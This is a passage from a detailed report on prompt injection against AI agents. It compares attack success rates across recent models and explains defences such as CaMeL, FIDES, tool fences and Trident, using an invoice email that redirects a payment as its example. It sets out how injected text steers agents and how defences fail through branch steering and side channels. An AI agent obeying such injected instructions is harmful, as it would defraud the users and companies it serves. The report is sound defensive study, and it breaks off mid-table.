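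So a low attack success rate in a static test is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. Surviving an adaptive test is better evidence but not proof, since a stronger attacker may still succeed. Nasr and colleagues say an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Injection rates for the models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports both static and adaptive tests. The static benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a security company, which collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions and tested them in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases within one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

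The remaining tests used either attackers that refine their texts or attacks that professional testers had written against an older Claude model. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios | Successful attempts with safeguards | Broken scenarios with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
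| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. For the browsing test, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The zero in the browsing row is encouraging, but nobody had adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. The coding figures are biased towards overstating the risk, because Gray Swan had optimised the attackers on the same 40 scenarios and gave them 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this far more generous to attackers than real conditions, where they do not know the target system and repeated attempts may give them away.

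The coding rates also partly measure Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests is triggered. All the successful attacks by the stronger coding attacker came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this may overstate its resistance, since the filter had probably diverted many of the more aggressive attacks. The product's security for users depends on both models.

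Rates from different developers are hard to compare because their tests differ. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, but on a different test from Anthropic's. The security company PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. An attack success rate of zero on other benchmarks may therefore reflect weak attacks more than a resistant model.

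The attack success rate for the same model can change between versions of a benchmark. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within fifteen attempts in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios and changed some test settings.

Newer models are not always more resistant to injected instructions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 as well, as it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

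### Why the rate for one attempt is not enough

Indirect injection succeeded far more often against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, when attackers could try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures, which show attackers succeeding in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If the attempts were independent, as in the earlier example of a product that misses 5% of attacks, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, well above the reported 63%. The attempts are therefore correlated, with attacks repeatedly failing in some scenarios and succeeding fairly easily in others.

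The figures fit a simple model much better. In this model, attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%.

| Attempts | Same chance in every scenario | Two kinds of scenario | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

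The real scenarios surely vary more than this, and those that resisted a hundred attempts might not resist a thousand. But the model shows why an average can mislead a company. An attacker who sends forty emails has about a 95% chance of success if the company's invoice process resembles the vulnerable scenarios, and none if it resembles the resistant ones. The company cannot tell from the 4.7% figure which kind of process it has.

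The probes in Fable 5.1's harder coding test had a similarly uneven effect. They cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of broken scenarios only fell from 38 to 36. They therefore help much more against an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand companies than against one who can try the same company 200 times unnoticed.

Developers should therefore publish the attack success rate for one attempt and for many, along with the share of scenarios that attackers can break. Many have not done so. When VentureBeat compared the disclosures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, only Anthropic had published how attack success rises with repeated attempts.

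### Fewer incidents without a guarantee

Narisetty and colleagues argue that training and filtering cannot guarantee that a model will refuse an injected instruction, because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. They quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In a passage that Willison quoted in August 2025, the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have improved a lot since then, but the argument about instructions and data still holds, and the coding tests show what a strong attacker can do.

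Wang and colleagues also found that none of the eight defences they tested combined trustworthiness, utility and speed. Text-level defences were efficient but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

These defences still have some use. Narisetty and colleagues accept them as one layer among several, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may well be most of what a company receives. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter on incoming text with a check on each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this combination stopped every attack in their benchmark that would otherwise have succeeded, either by blocking a call or by sending it to a person. It interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues had tailored the defence to their own benchmark, so it would probably do worse elsewhere.

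Training and filters also protect answers that never lead to a tool call. Suppose a financial controller asks the mail agent for a summary of the invoice, and hidden text makes the agent report that the supplier has already confirmed its new account by phone. The controller may then change the supplier's record by hand. A check on the agent's tool calls would find nothing wrong, because the agent only read an email and wrote a paragraph. A model that ignored the hidden text, or a filter that removed it, would prevent the false report.

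## Keeping untrusted text out of planning

Defences based on training and filters still let the same model read the email and choose the tool calls. Other defences separate these jobs, so the model that plans the work never sees text an outsider could have written. An instruction in the email then cannot add a step to the plan, but the email can still supply a false account number.

### Two models and a controller

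*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the basic design. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, written in ordinary code, carries out the privileged model's calls and keeps all untrusted text in named variables.

Suppose a user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and tells the privileged model that it is ready. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user, without ever receiving the text of the email or the summary.

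The summary has to stay hidden too, because the quarantined model may have copied an instruction into it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, such as "invoice" and "newsletter", because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Users can also be tricked into pasting an attacker's text, which the system then treats as a trusted request.

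Debenedetti and colleagues found a further flaw, which Willison (2025) accepts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

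### A program for the invoice

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL at Google DeepMind to fix this. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python before it sees any tool results. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks which values each new value came from.

Suppose that a single CaMeL agent has all the tools in the invoice example, and that the supplier is called Harlow Ltd. The privileged model might write this:

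```python
email   = find_email("latest invoice from Harlow Ltd")
invoice = quarantined_model("Extract the amount and account number",
                            email, output=Invoice)
create_payment(supplier="Harlow Ltd",
               account=invoice.account,
               amount=invoice.amount)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the planted line. It has no tools, and its answer must fit the `Invoice` format, which holds an amount and an account number. The planted line cannot make the agent edit the supplier record, forward the email or pay twice, because the program contains no such steps. The line can still change the amount and account number, and the program's last statement would then pay the fraudster.

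CaMeL's policy checks are meant to stop this. The interpreter tags each value with "capabilities", which record where the value came from and who may read it. The company could set a policy that `create_payment` accepts an account number only from the user or the supplier records. Since `invoice.account` came from the email, the interpreter would refuse the payment or ask the user to approve it.

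A more careful program would replace the last statement with these lines:

```python
record = find_supplier("Harlow Ltd")
if invoice.account == record.account:
    create_payment(supplier="Harlow Ltd",
                   account=record.account,
                   amount=invoice.amount)
else:
    ask_user("The invoice and our records show different accounts.")
```

The planted line no longer determines where the money goes, but it still influences whether the agent pays and how much. A policy requiring a trusted amount would block every invoice that arrives by email, so the company would need another limit, such as requiring a match with the purchase order.

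*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes but cannot add new ones. The paper also shows that the guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent passes text to another.

Injected text can do harm through branches that already exist in the plan. If the privileged model had written a branch that calls `update_supplier` whenever an email announces a new account, the planted line could trigger it without violating control-flow integrity.

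Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for many situations it cannot see. Their programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. In one attack, they disguised an advert as a cookie notice. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert, which led to the attacker's site.

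### Labels and how they combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and works out the label of anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies the same idea to an agent choosing one call at a time instead of writing a whole program first.

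Each label in FIDES records the data's integrity, which is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and its confidentiality, which is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES gives the result the join (⊔) of their labels, so the result is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

Suppose the company's accounts clerk and its buyer may both read the supplier record. The invoice email went from the sender to the clerk, so those two may read it. If a model writes a comparison of the record and the email, its label is:

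```
supplier record    (T, {clerk, buyer})
email              (U, {clerk, sender})

comparison         (T ⊔ U, {clerk, buyer} ∩ {clerk, sender})
                 = (U, {clerk})
```

The comparison gets this label even if the model ignored most of the email, because FIDES does not determine which parts of a prompt influenced the answer.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

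- A consequential action, such as a payment, requires trusted data.
- A message may go only to people who are allowed to read its contents.

Under the first policy, the agent could not make a payment based on the comparison. Under the second, it could send the comparison to the clerk but not to the sender, who would otherwise learn which account the company has on file. The agent also could not send the comparison to the buyer, because the buyer was not a recipient of the email, even though the company might not object.

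Once a simple agent opened the email, its whole prompt would become untrusted, and the policy would block any later payment. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool result in a variable if its label is more restrictive than the prompt's, and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also inspect the contents, but then the prompt takes on their label.

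Hiding lets a policy treat the decision to make a call separately from the call's arguments. For an email, the company could require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body. For a payment, it could require a trusted account number as well.

FIDES can also limit how much information an answer from the quarantined model can contain. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is enough to report whether an email contains a meeting request but too little to carry an instruction. A policy can therefore let the planner act on such an answer even though it came from untrusted text, but the answer may still be wrong. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

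In those tests, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. But the researchers had labelled as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack uses. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, and a company has to get the labels right without a list of the attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

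### Label creep

Labels only become more restrictive as data mixes. If the orchestrator reads the text of the invoice email, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, including its orders to the other agents. If one of those orders updates the supplier record, the record becomes untrusted too, and next month's payment fails the check even if the supplier really did change banks. This is called label creep, or label explosion in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which points out that labels are no longer useful once every piece of data has all of them.

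In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent it. They simulated thousands of tasks in which some tool calls introduced a high-sensitivity label, and any agent that received labelled data kept the label permanently. They measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a policy might block those calls.

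How the agents were arranged made some difference. In one test, five agents shared a task of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive. The share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher when all messages went through a central orchestrator, as in the invoice example, than when agents could communicate directly. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the share. Using more agents did too, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls affected. The simulation used no language models and did not include hidden variables or cleared memories, so a system like FIDES should have fewer affected calls.

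The usual remedy is controlled exceptions. Declassification permits a specified release of confidential data, and endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

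The clerk should check the amount and endorse only that. Endorsing the whole invoice email would make the system treat the false account number as trusted in every later step.

### Removing tools before the agent reads

A simpler defence is to take tools away. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proved when this is enough to prevent leaks and checked the proofs with the Isabelle proof assistant. The result covers agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted content. A model does the steps that involve language, and may obey instructions in the text it reads. A runtime monitor, which is trusted code, allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

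The classical standard for preventing leaks is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker observes depends on the user's private data. This is too strict for many useful agents, such as one that replies to meeting requests using the user's calendar. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text.

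A leak involves two runs, r₁ and r₂, with different private data, s₁ and s₂. The attacker sends the same content in both but observes a difference:

`Sec(r₁) = s₁,  Sec(r₂) = s₂,  Act(r₁) = Act(r₂),  Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)`

Here `Sec` is the private data in a run, `Act` is what the attacker sends and `Obs` is what the attacker sees. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such leak, the reference agent can also leak the same pair s₁ and s₂ when it starts with the same memory and trusted inputs. The calendar assistant can still be relatively secure if an injection makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. It is not relatively secure if the injection also obtains a password-reset code, because the reference agent never sends one.

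The definition can be too lenient. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a PIN and learn whether the guess is right, and an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as "relatively secure", because for any two PINs there is some guess that would have told them apart. Dongol acknowledges this and offers a stricter version, which the agent fails.

The main theorem concerns a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never grants any of them back. Dongol proved that any fixed plan is then relatively secure, under these conditions:

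- Each injected instruction makes a single tool call. It does not run a longer program or alter the plan's data.
- The model may obey at any point, but when it does so cannot depend on private data or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's outgoing calls, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.
- The run ends. For runs that may continue for ever, the theorem also needs the model to stop obeying at some point so that the plan can proceed.

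The proof matches the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has received no injected instructions. After that read, the monitor silently blocks every injected call while the reference agent waits at the same step of the plan. Both agents then continue identically, so the attacker sees the same thing in either case.

The timing of the fence matters, as three of Dongol's examples show. In each, the plan itself contains the step that removes the tool for sending messages:

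| Example | Order of steps | What an injected instruction can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, remove the tool | The secret, before the tool is gone |
| Middle fence | Read the email, remove the tool, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early fence | Remove the tool, then read the email | Nothing |

The middle fence may be unsafe even though the agent reads the secret only after losing the tool. Agents often keep data from earlier sessions, and the email could make the agent send that data.

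The theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, as in the ordinary loop that many agents use, because they have no fixed plan and so no reference agent. It does not cover multi-agent systems either, so the invoice example is excluded for both reasons. Dongol also leaves out hijacking, in which the agent takes an unwanted action without leaking anything. A fence would stop an extra payment that the email demanded, but the theorem does not guarantee that a payment in the plan goes to the right account.

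A fence can also stop the agent from doing its job. If the monitor removed `create_payment` when the agent opened the invoice, the agent could not pay it. Dongol's definition does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Even a monitor that refuses every call counts as secure under that definition. A variant of the fence restores the tools once the agent starts a new session in which the model retains no untrusted text. The plan could save the invoice amount as a value, start a new session and then pay the account on record.

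### Fewer completed tasks and more tokens

Narisetty and colleagues cite figures showing that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be small and cheap because extracting data is easier than planning. It could run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the planner never sees the emails.

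The policy checks can reduce task completion much more than separating the two models does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that switching on CaMeL's checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. This matters for the invoice because separating the models does not by itself stop a payment to a false account number.

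Costa and colleagues measured a similar loss. They ran AgentDojo's user tasks with GPT-4o and no attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the policy already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably lose fewer completions. But many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. A better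 model would not help with those.

Kolluri and colleagues object to comparisons with an agent that has no checks, because many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. They ran each agent on OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the AgentDojo tasks it finished without any approval. The ordinary agent finished 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. A version of FIDES called Prudentia, which tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can plan around them, finished 59.1%. Labels can therefore reduce the work of approving actions for a company that already requires approvals.

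The defence reduces performance more when the planner cannot predict what it will find. With the defence, the computer-use agents that Foerster and colleagues tested kept at most 57% of the performance of undefended frontier models.

### False answers and side channels

None of these designs makes the quarantined model reliable. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could make the model return an empty summary. Such an instruction could also make it return the false phone confirmation described earlier, and the policy would let the agent show that confirmation to the user.

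Information can also escape through side channels, where the attacker learns something from whether or when the agent acts rather than from what it sends. In Dongol's example with CaMeL-style tags, the plan sends a stranger either 1 or 0, depending on an answer from a quarantined model that has read private notes. Both numbers are public, so each message passes the check, but the choice between them reveals one bit about the notes. FIDES has the same gap by design. Costa and colleagues argue that closing it completely would rule out almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read something confidential.

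A stricter system can also label decisions. In *SPA* (2026), every step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition that led to it. CaMeL has an optional strict mode with the same purpose. But in the more careful invoice program, the payment depends on a comparison with the email, so this rule would mark the payment as untrusted. A policy that required trusted payments would then refuse it even when the account numbers matched.

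Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first occurs when a program changes a variable only inside a branch. If a secret causes the program to skip that branch, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, even though that value now reveals something about the secret. An email cannot add such code to the plan, so the leak occurs only if the privileged model writes it.

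The second leak comes from the ordinary code around the interpreter, which reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest.

Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language, LLMbda, whose interpreter also serves as the agent's harness. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run code, and checked the proof in Lean. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

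## When untrusted data must decide the next step

Separating the planner from the email works best when the planner can write its plan before anything opens the email, but often it can't. A user who asks an agent to deal with a supplier's email wants it to find out what the supplier needs and then choose the right tools. Attackers exploit this dependence on the email's text, because a fraudster can use it to add steps to the agent's work just as a supplier can. In June, Narisetty and colleagues called this the deepest open problem for defences that isolate the planner, because nobody had a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

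### How much a request leaves to the email

*Trident* (2026), a November paper on a defence of the same name, sorts requests by how much of the plan they leave to outside content. Applied to the invoice, the three kinds look like this:

| Dependence | Request | What the email decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Pay Harlow Ltd $4,200 to the account on file and forward its email to the buyer." | No action. The agent only passes the text on. |
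| Partial | "Harlow has emailed about the March order. Settle what it asks for from the operating account." | Which actions to take, and how many |
| Full | "Do what Harlow's email says." | Everything |

The partial request names a supplier, an order and an account to pay from, which a policy can enforce. But the company cannot set exact permissions in advance, because the amount and the list of tasks are in the email.

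No policy can reliably protect the full request. Suppose the email directs payment to a new account. Harlow may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have broken into Harlow's mailbox and written the same words. The request, the text and the sender's address are identical in both cases, so a policy based only on these must treat both the same way, either blocking a payment the user wanted or allowing a theft. A phone call to Harlow could establish which happened, but it would rely on evidence from outside the task.

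### Why two counts of AgentDojo disagree

AgentDojo contains few tasks of this kind, although estimates differ. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as needing dynamic planning. *Trident* cites Costa and colleagues' figure of 20 data-dependent tasks.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls, with one final answer, solves it whatever the data contain. If `S(d)` is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data are `d`, the condition is:

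`⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,  taken over every possible d`

Forwarding the three latest emails meets this condition, because the agent can pass on their contents in a variable without reading them. A task fails the condition if it asks the agent to create a calendar event only when one of the emails requests a meeting, because the right calls then depend on the emails' contents. By this test, about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, but only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks.

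Li and colleagues ask instead whether an agent can predict the whole sequence of calls from the user's request. They treat paying a bill stored in a file as static because the agent always reads the file and then sends money. A planner could also prepare for the meeting request by writing an "if" statement before it reads any email. The different criteria probably explain much of the gap, but Li and colleagues do not list their six tasks, so the two counts cannot be compared task by task.

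### Ten defences on open-ended tasks

AgentDyn, published in February, has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which need dynamic planning. Li and colleagues paired them with attacker goals to make 560 test cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank might refuse a payment until the agent enters a one-time code from an email. A defence that ignores every outside instruction will therefore fail the task.

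These are the results with GPT-4o, except that MetaSecAlign is itself a model, trained from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
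| MetaSecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the defences that stopped attacks also kept the agent from completing its tasks. PIGuard and Protect AI could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard2 discards a whole tool result when it detects an injection, including any information the agent needs. Tool Filter uses a model to remove tools that the request does not seem to require, and this often removes one that is needed for a later step. CaMeL, which sets its program in advance, completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. MetaSecAlign had the best balance of security and task completion, although attacks on it succeeded more than four times as often as they did in the AgentDojo benchmark.

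Agents in the test kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without it, which put defences that rely on a person at a disadvantage. AgentDyn is also better evidence about lost work than about security, because its standard attack is a fixed template that newer models mostly resist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence completed 71.7% of the tasks, and the template succeeded against it in 0.9% of cases. Attacks that the researchers adapted by hand raised this to only 3.0%.

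### One long plan with many branches

A planner that must finish its plan before reading anything can still prepare many branches, as in the computer-use agents of Foerster and colleagues. At each step, a separate model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with an expected condition, and the program takes one of its prepared branches. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

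With prepared branches, the system succeeded within three attempts on 58% of 60 tasks, compared with 18% for a version whose planner had no guidance on checking and fallbacks. Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks often depend less on live data than they seem to, because a planner can foresee much of what may appear on the screen.

These agents kept 57% of frontier performance when allowed five attempts at each task. On the 109 tasks in that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the defence succeeded on 57% within five attempts but on only 28% at the first. Counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds assumes that something can recognise the successful one. This measure is poorly suited to payments, since a company cannot make five payments and keep only the correct one.

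Branches also help only with steps that someone foresaw. A planner could prepare for a mismatched account number, a missing purchase order or an invoice in the wrong currency. But if Harlow's email asks the company to return two damaged parts and resend a tax form, the plan probably has no branch for that.

### Trident's three models

Trident lets the planner use information from the email to choose each step, but restricts what information it receives. It divides the work among three models, and a runtime monitor checks everything they produce.

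| Part | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner model | The user's request, the tool definitions and the monitor's replies | Proposes tool calls and asks questions about hidden text |
| Data model | The untrusted text, the user's request and one question at a time | Fills in an answer form, with no tools and no memory |
| Policy model | The user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool definitions | Writes the task's permissions before any untrusted text arrives |
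| Monitor | All outputs | Checks each one in ordinary code |

An answer from the data model can contain two kinds of field. A control field has a fixed list of permitted values, such as yes or no, and the planner may see it. A payload field can hold anything, such as an account number or a drafted reply, and stays in a named variable whose contents the planner cannot see, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

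FIDES can restrict a single answer to one bit, but it doesn't track the total across answers, and ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations. In Trident, the administrator sets an influence budget of β bits for the whole task. A control field with n possible values uses log₂ n bits of that budget, whichever value comes back, so a yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit and a choice among eight options uses 3.

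An attacker can also send signals through failures, for instance by writing text that makes a query fail or a payment break a rule. The planner receives "OK" or "FAIL" and may change its plan. Each reply uses one bit of a separate feedback budget σ, unless trusted information alone determines the reply. The monitor reserves this bit before it runs the query or call, and blocks the operation if too little budget remains.

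These budgets replace labels on the planner's decisions, which avoids label creep in those decisions. Stored values keep their labels, so an account number from the email remains untrusted however many questions the planner asks about it.

### Permissions with a blank to fill in

The policy model has to permit a payment before it knows whom the company will pay. Trident handles this with templates, which are rules with a blank. For example:

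```
permit one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ,
if θ comes from a supplier record on file
```

The administrator writes the templates. The policy model selects the ones a task needs and can make them stricter but not looser. After the agent looks up Harlow in the supplier records, the monitor, without using a model, sets θ to the account on record. The rule then allows one payment, so it would not cover a second invoice hidden in the same email.

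The planted account number cannot fill the blank, because it came from the email. If Harlow has changed banks, someone must correct the supplier record first. If an agent could edit that record based on the email, the attacker could get around the template, so the administrator has to protect the record as well.

Templates sit within three layers of policy. The root policy is the administrator's permanent limit, the ceiling narrows it to one task, and the task policy states what the agent may do now. Before the task starts, a checker proves that each layer allows only calls that the next wider one allows:

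`A(task policy) ⊆ A(ceiling) ⊆ A(root policy)`

Here `A` is the set of calls that a policy permits. If a call satisfies the root policy but not the two narrower policies, the monitor asks the user to approve it. If a call violates the root policy, it fails and the monitor doesn't ask, so a deceived user cannot approve it.

### What the 2^(β+σ) bound guarantees

*Trident* proves that an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) observable traces when the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's replies are fixed. A trace lists the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that ran, but not the contents of sealed values.

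Suppose a company has seven suppliers, and the planner sends a query to find which of them, if any, sent the invoice. The answer has eight possible values and uses 3 bits of β. The query's success or failure uses 1 bit of σ. The attacker can therefore select at most 2^(3+1) = 16 traces. The actual number is nine, because a failed query returns no supplier. If the planner then proposes a payment, the reply uses another bit and the bound rises to 32.

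The proof has two steps. Until a charged reply differs, the planner has seen the same text and made the same random choices in every run, so it makes the same proposals. The charged replies therefore determine the trace. The second step counts the possible series of replies as a tree. Suppose `r` bits remain and the next reply has `d` possible values and costs `c` bits, where `c` is at least log₂ `d`. If each branch can lead to at most 2^(r−c) endings, the total is:

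`d × 2^(r−c)  ≤  2^c × 2^(r−c)  =  2^r`

The bound comes from working back from the endings to the start. If both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change the trace. Trident's developers checked the proofs in Lean and separately verified selected parts of the monitor's Python code. The theorem assumes that tools correctly declare what they read and change, and that the planner cannot observe timing.

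The bound limits how many courses of action an attacker can choose from, but not how harmful they are. One of the 16 may be harmful. For example, the email could make the data model return the wrong supplier, which the planner might then pay. As with branch steering, a single yes-or-no answer can be enough to cause harm.

The count does not include sealed values. If the attacker raises the invoice from $4,200 to $4,900 and the planner passes the amount on without seeing it, the trace stays the same. Only the template's $5,000 cap limits the loss, even if both budgets are zero.

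The budgets that real tasks need also allow too many traces for anyone to inspect. In tests on data-dependent tasks, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Together that is roughly 24 to 36 bits, or between 17 million and 69 billion traces. Most of the practical protection therefore has to come from the policies, which limit the calls that can appear in any trace.

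The number of possible routes through a branching plan grows similarly, since a path with twenty yes-or-no checks allows up to about a million. The company could still read every branch before the run, although that would mean reading 213 lines for each task. Trident's planner, by contrast, chooses later steps only after it receives the earlier answers.

### Results on ReplanInject

Trident's developers built a benchmark called ReplanInject, with 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. The agent's choice of steps does not depend on untrusted content in two tasks, depends partly on it in 40 and depends entirely on it in three. Each attack is inside text the agent must read, so a defence cannot score well by avoiding it. Every task has two attacker goals and four styles of injection, which makes 360 attacked runs, and the developers repeated the set three times.

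Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack, depending on which of four models it used. The table compares it with other defences. FIDES appears twice because its released version can ask the user to approve calls that its policy would block. The attack figures assume that the user approves every request.

| Defence | Completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Requests per attacked run, GPT-4.1 | Completed under attack, Sonnet 4.5 |
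|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | None | 58.9% |
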